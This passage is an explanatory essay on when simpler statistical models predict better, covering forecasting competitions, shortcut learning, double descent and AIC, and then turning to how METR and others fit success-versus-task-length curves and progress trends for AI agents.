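The best fraction of the estimated slope to keep is b²/(b² + v), where b is the true slope and v is the variance of its estimate. This is one half if the true slope is one standard error from zero. Halving the estimated slope beats both keeping it in full and dropping it whenever the true slope is between about 0.58 and 1.73 standard errors from zero. Yearly series in M3 could be as short as 14 observations, so imprecise slope estimates were probably common. Trends that fade after the last observation would favour damping even more.

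Simple methods did less well in the fourth round. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports how 61 methods performed on 100,000 series. The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. It was nearly 10% more accurate than the main benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. But complexity alone did not improve accuracy. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that benchmark, and only one beat a forecast that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season.

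By the fifth round, the best flexible methods were clearly ahead. *M5 accuracy competition* (2022) reports that entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products across 42,840 series, including totals by product, store and state. The winning team averaged several models built from decision trees and was more than 20% more accurate than the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. The series were closely related and came with prices and a calendar of events, so a flexible model could learn from one product how another would respond to a holiday. Still, only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, so a typical team would have done better with exponential smoothing.

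Green and Armstrong's 2015 review, *Simple versus complex forecasting*, found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and the balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers with numerical comparisons, complex methods increased the error by 27% on average. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecasts can easily understand it, which has little to do with the number of parameters. The M4 and M5 forecasting competitions have since produced large counterexamples.

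Pretrained forecasting models also challenge the verdict of 2015. Developers train these large neural networks on huge collections of time series, then use them to forecast a new series without fitting them to it. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared them with traditional methods on the 100 forecasting tasks in *fev-bench*, and the best pretrained models outperformed exponential smoothing and other statistical baselines. However, the benchmark comes from Amazon, which also develops a leading family of these models. Public test series may also resemble the training data or be part of it.

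As with the lotteries, flexible models do worse when their training data don't resemble the new problem. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, Toner and colleagues (2025) tested flexible, pretrained models on records of demand for cloud computing. Simple linear models consistently beat them, and some of the pretrained models produced erratic forecasts.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

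Research on image recognition provides strong evidence against a general preference for simple models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a wide range of classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each classifier's accuracy on images like those in its training set and on shifted images, such as newly collected photographs, satellite pictures from later years or wildlife pictures from other cameras. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on rescaled axes, the results for many of these shifts lay close to a straight line, and classifiers that did better on familiar images also did better on shifted ones, whatever their design, size or length of training.

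Under shifts like these, an analyst can select a model by its held-out accuracy on the old data, without also favouring simpler models. Accuracy still falls, often by a lot, when the images change, so the old score predicts how models will rank on the new images much better than it predicts their accuracy.

The same paper found that the relationship was weak for some artificial corruptions of images and for tissue slides from a different hospital. Later work found cases where it reverses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) shows that the classifiers with the highest accuracy on familiar data can be among the worst on shifted data, and argues that earlier studies missed this because their classifiers were too alike. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) produced a reversal with mislabelled training data and irrelevant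 features. A flexible classifier uses such features to memorise the wrong labels, which does little harm until the features change.

The engineering benchmark described earlier is another reason for caution, because improvements on old data predicted improvements under a mild shift but not in ranges with no training data. The shifted photographs in the image studies show the same kinds of objects, so most of what a classifier learned about them still applies.

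### Simple rules that hold by accident

A preference for simplicity can also do harm. Suppose a classifier must distinguish waterbirds from land birds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training pictures have water behind them. "Water in the background" is a simpler rule than one based on beaks and feathers, and it is almost as accurate on those pictures, but it fails on a duck photographed in a field. Machine-learning researchers call such cues spurious features or shortcuts. Neural networks are prone to relying on them because they tend to learn simple rules first.

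Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut. The theory in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of N pictures, we can first describe a rule and then correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule).

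We assume the learner chooses the rule that takes the fewest bits in total, counting the bits needed to describe the rule and to encode the labels using it. The description length of each rule is fixed, but the bits for the labels grow with the data, so the best rule can change as N increases. The table gives an invented example with three rules. The shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and 0.6 bits per label. A robust rule based on the bird itself takes 500 bits to describe and 0.4 bits per label. The third rule, which recognises where each picture was taken and uses local regularities, takes 5,000 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per label.

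| Pictures | Shortcut | Robust rule | Location-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **650** | 900 | 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 6,050 | **4,500** | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 60,050 | 40,500 | **35,000** |

The learner chooses the shortcut below 2,250 pictures, the robust rule between 2,250 and 45,000, and the location-specific rule above 45,000. In the middle range, a preference for simplicity keeps it from choosing the location-specific rule, which may fail at a new location. With fewer than 2,250 pictures, the same preference makes it choose the shortcut. More data therefore improves robustness when the total passes 2,250 but reduces it when the total passes 45,000. If the shortcut were less accurate, at 0.7 bits per label, the learner would switch to the robust rule at 1,500 pictures.

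Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some added noise. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A watermark at the edge of the picture was highly informative but hard to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns specific to one environment.

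They measured each rule's complexity by how much data a network needed to learn it, adding up the network's excess prediction error on new examples until its learning levelled off. They then calculated the sample size at which the optimal rule should change and compared it with the sample size at which trained networks changed the feature they relied on most. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. In the experiments with watermarks, the networks' reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate sample sizes and then declined.

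The networks switched between rules gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory also assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, which is rarely true outside a designed experiment. Nobody has shown that it can predict switching points in ordinary photographs, where the possible rules are not known in advance. But the experiment still shows that the simplest adequate rule can be the wrong one, and that collecting more data of the same kind does not necessarily fix this.

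### Why parameter counts fail in very large networks

The same kind of network, with the same number of parameters, can learn every rule in the digit experiment, so a penalty based on that number can't distinguish between the rules. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) found the same problem when they trained standard image networks on correct labels and then on random ones. The networks fitted both almost perfectly, although only what they learned from the correct labels could be of any use on new images.

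The formulas for AIC and AICc also stop working when a model has at least as many coefficients as there are observations. Such a model can usually fit every point exactly, so the residual sum of squares is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. AICc's correction divides by n − k − 1, which becomes negative. Because infinitely many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the prediction depends on which one the training procedure finds.

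Linear regression shows what happens. When many settings fit exactly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With p independent standard normal inputs and noise variance σ², fitting the noise adds the following to the expected squared error at a new input:

σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1.

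The table shows the results of these formulas for 100 observations. The last column gives the average share of the real signal's variance that the fit misses, assuming the model contains the true relation.

| Coefficients | Error from noise, in units of σ² | Share of signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
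| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The error from noise rises until the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations, then falls. A model with 1,000 coefficients is less affected by noise than one with 50, because it fits the noise with many tiny coefficients whose effects mostly cancel at a new input. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) called this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* and also demonstrated it in neural networks and decision trees.

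The last column shows that, with no information about which inputs matter, the largest model filters out almost all of the signal along with the noise. Large models predict well only if the training procedure favours the kind of pattern that is there, for example when the signal lies in the few directions in which the inputs vary most. The procedure's bias towards certain patterns therefore matters more than the parameter count. This bias is also a form of simplicity, and it can favour a shortcut as easily as a lasting pattern. The calculation also assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution. Directions that barely varied in the training data, and so contributed little to any prediction there, can matter a great deal after a shift.

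### What "simpler" means

So far, "simple" has meant having few parameters, ruling out most patterns, needing little data to learn or being easy to explain. A model can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. The curve sin(ax) has one adjustable parameter, but if the inputs are suitably spaced, it can match any sequence of positive and negative outcomes with the right value of a. A straight line has two parameters but can change sign only once.

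The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought AIC into this debate in 1994 with *How to Tell when Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. Philosophers had long struggled to explain why scientists should prefer simple theories without assuming that nature is simple. Akaike's theorem seemed to provide such an explanation by showing that the number of parameters helps us estimate how accurate a model's predictions will be.

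Forster and Sober also raised what they called the sub-family problem. Suppose an analyst fits a cubic with four coefficients, assuming that the noise variance is known. She then defines a new model that contains only the fitted curve, with its coefficients fixed. The new model fits equally well and has no adjustable parameters, so its AIC is 8 points lower. By doing the same with the largest model available, she can always select the closest fit, and the penalty for complexity has no effect.

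They answered that the frozen curve's score is misleading in this case, even though it is statistically unbiased. They compared it to weighing an object on a kitchen scale and then adding or subtracting 10 kilograms depending on a coin toss. The result is correct on average, but anyone who saw the coin knows that this reading is wrong.

In *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022) argue that AIC is reliable only if the analyst has a reason, independent of the data, for considering each candidate. Suppose the analyst fits a cubic, freezes its four coefficients at their fitted values, and scores the resulting curve as a model with no adjustable parameters. Another sample would have produced a different frozen curve, so the score has to be judged over the whole procedure of fitting and freezing, and by that standard it is biased. In ten million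 simulated samples, it overstated the frozen curve's expected log-likelihood on new data by an average of 4.00 units, one for each frozen coefficient.

The same formula can deserve a good score or a bad one, depending on whether the analyst proposed it in advance. Fatollahi and Alishahi also simulated a fixed curve near the truth and looked at the samples in which the best cubic happened to fall close to it. In those samples, the fixed curve's advantage over the full cubic model averaged 3.2 log units, of which only 0.4 was overstatement.

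In curve fitting, an analyst who knows that a success rate can't exceed 100% may fix the curve's ceiling there without counting it as a parameter. If she instead sets the ceiling at 90% because the plotted points level off near there, she has fitted a parameter and should count it. Adding many candidate models without a reason is similar to fitting parameters without counting them. In the extreme case, every possible cubic is treated as a separate model with no parameters, and the one with the lowest AIC is the closest fit.

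Norton (2012) is more sceptical in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a draft chapter of a book on inductive reasoning. He argues that there is no universal principle that simpler hypotheses are better, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the case at hand. AIC's penalty follows from the assumptions used to derive it, above all that the model being tested contains the truth, and calling the penalty a reward for simplicity is an interpretation that we add afterwards.

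Norton supports this with a version of the frozen curve. He takes a model with two parameters and fixes one at its fitted value, which produces a one-parameter model with the same fit and a better score. The calculation includes only the remaining parameter, so only someone who knows where the model came from can tell whether it is really simpler or has a hidden parameter.

Norton writes that we can expect the hypothesis AIC selects to extrapolate well only if the truth is among the models considered. He cites cases from Myrvold and Harper in which AIC fails to select a hypothesis that extrapolates well, but they do not trouble him because he never thought AIC had this ability. The limitation is more serious for forecasters than for Norton, since they rarely have the true model.

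His condition is too weak because, in the saturating example, AIC would barely have favoured the true curve over the quadratic. It is also too strict, because a false formula with a ceiling extrapolated fairly well in that example, where the ceiling mattered more than the exact formula.

### Conditions under which simplicity helps

If Norton is right, the argument for a simpler model should rest on a specific fact that justifies its restriction. In the simplest case, an effect is too small to estimate from the available data, so leaving out a term, or shrinking it as the Theta method does, removes more error than it adds. This advantage gets smaller as data accumulate, which fits the contrast between the short series of M3 and the thousands of related series in M5.

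In other cases, the restriction still holds under the new conditions, where a flexible model has little or no data. Prospect theory's rule for combining prizes with probabilities is an example. An analyst can partly check for this situation before seeing any new outcomes, because it depends on the inputs. Andrews and colleagues predicted the ratio of the random forest's transfer error to prospect theory's using only the lotteries in the two groups and the sample sizes. Their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.76, compared with 2.57 for the best constant guess.

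The best single predictor of how much worse the forest did than prospect theory was whether the prizes varied in the training data. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. When one of those groups supplied the training data, the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's on average, compared with about 1.4 times for all other training groups. The gap also narrowed when the models learned from three groups instead of one, so broader training data can partly substitute for a good restriction.

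Andrews and colleagues compared each method's transfer error with the error it would have had if fitted to the target group. Refitting improved the black boxes much more than the economic models. A restrictive model is therefore most useful before the analyst has any outcomes from the new setting, and a flexible one may predict better once there are enough.

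## Predicting success from the length of a task

People often summarise an AI system's abilities with a two-parameter curve that predicts success from one input, the time a task takes a human. METR, the evaluator that holds out whole families of tasks, fits such a curve to each system and uses it to estimate a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the system works, since systems typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

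METR has plenty of data on software tasks that take minutes or a few hours. Forecasters and managers want predictions for longer tasks, much higher success rates and ordinary work, for which there is little or no data.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable timing, so an expert's estimate stands in. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For a task of length t, METR models the success rate as

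p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1 and a tenth if the slope is 0.6.

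METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, weighting each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen similar tasks in one family therefore have a total weight of four.

A system with a 50% success rate at a given task length may consistently succeed on some tasks of that length and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. AIC calculations should therefore not treat the 1,800 or so attempts per system as independent observations.

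### One slope for all systems

In March 2026 METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve, using roughly 230 tasks in about 80 families. For each system and family, METR fitted the curve without that system's attempts at the family, then predicted those attempts. This avoided the problem of repeated attempts.

The best method on both error measures was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems. With 20 systems, this curve needs 21 parameters instead of 40. The systems' true slopes may well differ, but the noise from estimating 20 separate slopes added more error than ignoring those differences did. The margin was small, and several other curves predicted nearly as well.

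METR's procedure seems to have left other systems' attempts at the held-out family in the data, which could slightly favour a shared slope. When Nguyen and Fithian removed families for all systems at once, the shared slope still beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

They then improved on the shared-slope logistic with a more flexible curve, replacing the logarithm of task length with a smooth increasing function that is the same for every system. METR had tried fitting a separate function of this kind for each system and gained nothing. The shared function had lower estimated errors than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures, so the improvement came from pooling the data, which made some flexibility useful.

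The fitted function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly match the logistic.

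Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which pulled every slope towards zero. A curve that is too flat falls to 50% at a longer task length, and there are few tasks long enough to correct the curve for a strong system. Fixing the mistake lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead, and predictions improved as the pull got stronger. In the limit, all systems share one slope. Both penalties make the model simpler, but only the second reflects the similarity of the systems' slopes.

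### How long is Claude Opus 4.6's horizon?

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the longest 50% horizon when METR made the comparison. The few long tasks barely constrain its curve, so its estimates vary more than those for most models. The table gives several of METR's estimates, and those marked "about" were calculated from the percentage changes METR published.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
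|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with the shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Own slope, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Own slope, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Own slope, private tasks only, adjusted | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

A curve of the wrong shape can distort the estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the system's record had improved. In the real data, the system sometimes fails very easy tasks. Such a failure adds 6.9 to the log loss if the curve gives it a probability of 0.1%, but only 2.3 if the probability is 10%. Minimising the loss therefore produces a flatter slope, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks,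 where there are few data points to constrain it.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To adjust for this, METR adds further noise to the lengths, observes how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to no noise. It could not rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

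METR considers the choice of tasks more important than the choice of curve. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains every estimate in the table. Only 19 tasks in the suite were longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and 4 reliably.

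### Tasks longer than any in the suite

Leaving out a family of tasks tests whether a curve predicts success on new kinds of software task at familiar lengths. This is mostly interpolation, because other families usually cover the same lengths. A test of the kind Busemeyer and Wang propose would fit the curves to shorter tasks, for example those under 2 hours, and score them on longer ones. The suite in METR's comparison had no task longer than 30 hours, so even this test could not check predictions for a 100-hour task. METR also calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

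Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to hold for longer tasks. The relation is already flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and Cotra, who works at METR, gives a reason to expect it to bend again. Debugging one fault is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project can usually be split into parts. If systems can plan and combine these parts, a project that takes months may be little harder than its longest indivisible piece. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a project well can take weeks.

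Longer tasks are the only remedy, and METR has begun to provide them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's measurements of newer systems. METR's new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

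### A constant rate of failure, or a falling one

The logistic is a convenient choice for the curve, but not the only reasonable one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Suppose a system has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Then

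p(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and one failed step ruined the whole. Ord compared the curve with METR's logistic for six systems and judged that it fitted about as well, with one parameter per system instead of two.

Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

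p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI system, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For humans it was 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate because all the systems deviated from it in the same direction. He reads the estimates as clustering around 0.6.

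The difference is clearest in the human data. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long. They actually succeeded on more than 20%, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.37 gives 22%. (Ord's first paper gives 6.25% as the constant-rate prediction for 12-hour tasks, which does not follow from his own squaring rule.)

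Hamilton suggests that a falling failure rate reflects an ability to correct errors. However, the data compare different tasks and do not follow a single attempt over time. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a system's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 72% at 1 hour. If the overall failure rate were constant too, success at 10 hours would be under 4%, but it is 25%, because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. A value of k below 1 is therefore useful for prediction even if no system recovers from mistakes.

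### What 50% implies about 99%

Many uses of AI require a success rate far above 50%. Under the Weibull curve,

horizon at p = h × (log p / log 0.5)^(1/k).

For p = 0.99, the ratio of logarithms is 0.0145. If a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours (720 minutes), its 99% horizon under a constant rate is 0.0145 × 720, or about 10 minutes. Under a Weibull with k = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.0145^(1/0.6) = 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is 37 seconds. The table also includes a logistic curve with a slope of 0.73, which gives it the same 80% horizon as the Weibull.

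| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 48 hours | Success at 480 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min | 6% | practically 0% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 37 s | 20% | 0.2% |
| Logistic, slope 0.73 | 1 h 49 min | 36 min | 82 s | 27% | 6% |

The parameters matter at least as much as the type of curve. At k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for the best systems, the Weibull's 99% horizon is 6.5 minutes. The ratio of the Weibull's 99% horizon to the logistic's also depends on the parameters, so Ord's figure of a twentieth isn't general. METR's published horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6 for the logistic and a k of about 0.5 for the Weibull. The 99% horizon is then about 19 seconds for the logistic and 8 seconds for the Weibull. With the shared slope, the logistic gives 2 minutes. METR's adjustment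 for errors in task lengths steepens both curves and raises the 19 and 8 seconds to roughly 70 and 40.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

### Why AIC cannot choose between the Weibull and the logistic

AIC can help decide between the constant rate and the Weibull, which has one more parameter for each system. But the Weibull and the logistic both have two parameters per system, so their penalties cancel under AIC, AICc or BIC:

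AIC of Weibull − AIC of logistic = −2 (log L of Weibull − log L of logistic).

The comparison depends only on fit, and the two models fit almost equally well. With the parameters in the table, their curves never differ by much more than one percentage point for tasks shorter than 12 hours. If the Weibull were the true model, its AIC on 230 independent tasks spread over the suite's range would on average be less than 1 below the logistic's, a negligible difference. Hamilton's results agree with this. BIC favoured the Weibull for seven systems and the logistic for seven others, and a joint analysis of all the systems slightly favoured the logistic.

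The curves differ where there is little data. For one-minute tasks, the failure rate is 1.3% under the Weibull and 0.8% under the logistic. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 2,500 independent one-minute tasks. For failure rates around 0.01%, Hamilton estimates that more than 10,000 tasks would be needed.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and Hamilton finds it the more natural account of how agents fail. Neither reason comes from the data, and the mixture example weakens both. Someone who needs a 99% success rate should collect many tasks of the relevant length, or plan for the whole range of curves.

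### From benchmark tasks to research at OpenAI

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the answers. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often AI agents finish, without human intervention, the tasks that its researchers delegate to them. The table gives the figures as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

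| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can estimate a rough time horizon from these figures by placing each group at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures has a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. METR's estimates for the older Opus 4.6 ranged from about 5 to 12 hours.

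Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those estimated from workplace data. He extrapolates by converting a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into the horizon that METR would be expected to measure. For the same systems, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one from Google's. For the best system available on 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from workplace data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

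Part of that gap does not depend on the extrapolation. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, roughly six times Naam's figure for OpenAI, and newer systems should do better on METR's tasks. But a gap of 33 times or more also depends on a conversion extrapolated far beyond the tasks METR used.

The workplace figure also depends on which curve is fitted. Fitted to the two October groups alone, a logistic curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a Weibull curve gives 10 minutes. Both are far below 2 hours, where the data in those groups begin.

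### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

METR's and OpenAI's human task times share a unit but differ in several ways. METR's human testers come to each task with little context, like new hires, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. A task that METR records as 4 hours might take an experienced insider one or two. If OpenAI's times refer to its own researchers, the same system would have a shorter horizon on OpenAI's scale even if the tasks were identical.

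METR gives all systems the same suite of tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate. They may give better agents harder work, which would hide progress, or learn which tasks agents handle well and delegate those, which would exaggerate it. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October.

Averages over mixed work also hide large differences between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained systems). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This announcement is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of 2 to 4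 hours if many of the delegated tasks are poorly defined.

Naam answers three objections in an addendum: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some workplace tasks may be impossible. To see how much the last could matter, suppose that a fifth of the delegated tasks could not succeed however good the agent was, perhaps because the idea behind the experiment was wrong. Dividing the October figures by 0.8 gives 57.5% and 43.75% for the feasible tasks. The 50% horizon rises from 2.2 to 4.1 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. No agent could reliably exceed 80% on the full set of tasks, so an 80% horizon would depend more on the tasks than on the agents. Impossible tasks would account for a factor of about 3, which is substantial but far short of 33.

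METR's own findings support the direction of Naam's argument. Systems did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. But there are exceptions. Cotra points to AI agents that wrote a browser and a C compiler when measured horizons were much shorter than the weeks or months these precisely specified projects would take a person.

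A 3-hour task at work is harder for an AI system than a 3-hour task in the benchmark suite, so the relation between task length and success differs between the two, and no curve fitted to the suite can correct for that. Length may also predict success much less well outside the suite. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relation between how long a task takes a human and whether AI succeeds at it, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

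A small sample of the actual work would help more. An employer could keep METR's shared slope of about 0.84 and re-estimate only the horizon. Forty independent tasks near the 50% point would determine the horizon to within a factor of about 2 in either direction, far less than the gap Naam describes. It is less certain that the slope applies to the employer's tasks. The slope is 0.66 in OpenAI's October figures but 1.0 in the March figures, so the employer should use the result only near the lengths and success rates in the sample.

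## Choosing a curve for AI progress over time

Forecasters who want to know what AI systems will do in 2028 need a curve over time as well as one over task length. They plot each system's time horizon, or its score on an index of ability, against its release date and extend the pattern. This reduces hundreds of tasks to a single point per system. If forecasters include only record-breaking systems, several years of progress may give them fewer than 20 points, which is very little data for comparing curves with a selection score.

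### Four curves with nearly equal scores

METR works in two steps. It estimates a horizon for each system, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, combined the steps in an item-response model, a standard tool in educational testing for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The probability that system i solves task j is

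1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the system's ability, bⱼ is the task's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, but two tasks of the same length can differ. Ability follows a curve in the release date, and Moss tried four. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals.

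| Curve for ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line (exponential growth of the horizon) | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

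The ELPD-LOO scores of the four curves differ by at most about 6 points, or 12 on AIC's scale. This difference is less decisive than it sounds, because each score is a sum over thousands of results and has a large sampling error. For example, if the difference between two curves' scores on a single result has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total difference over 3,000 independent results has a standard error of about 5.5.

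Even a larger gap would be weak evidence of how well the curves forecast. Holding out one result leaves the same system's other results in the data, and those already show how capable the system is, so the curve over time adds almost nothing to the prediction. To test the curves as forecasts, an analyst would have to hold out whole systems, starting with the most recent.

The forecasts differ much more than the scores. The line and the quadratic reach one month 10 months apart and 125 years 31 months apart, while the saturating curve reaches neither. The gap widens because going from one month to 125 years (1,500 months) requires about 10.6 doublings, which take nearly four years at the line's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months but only about two years on the quadratic.

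Moss's power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and its fitted exponent rules out slower growth. That conclusion depends on assuming a power law, since the saturating curve eventually flattens and scores about as well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. All the credible intervals are too narrow because the model treats human task times as known.

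### Older systems and the 80% horizon

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that a line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. Moss then refitted the curves with the older systems included, and the gap between the scores shrank to about 3 points. The older systems also introduced a visible kink. A single smooth curve has trouble following it, and comparing four smooth curves with one another can't reveal that problem.

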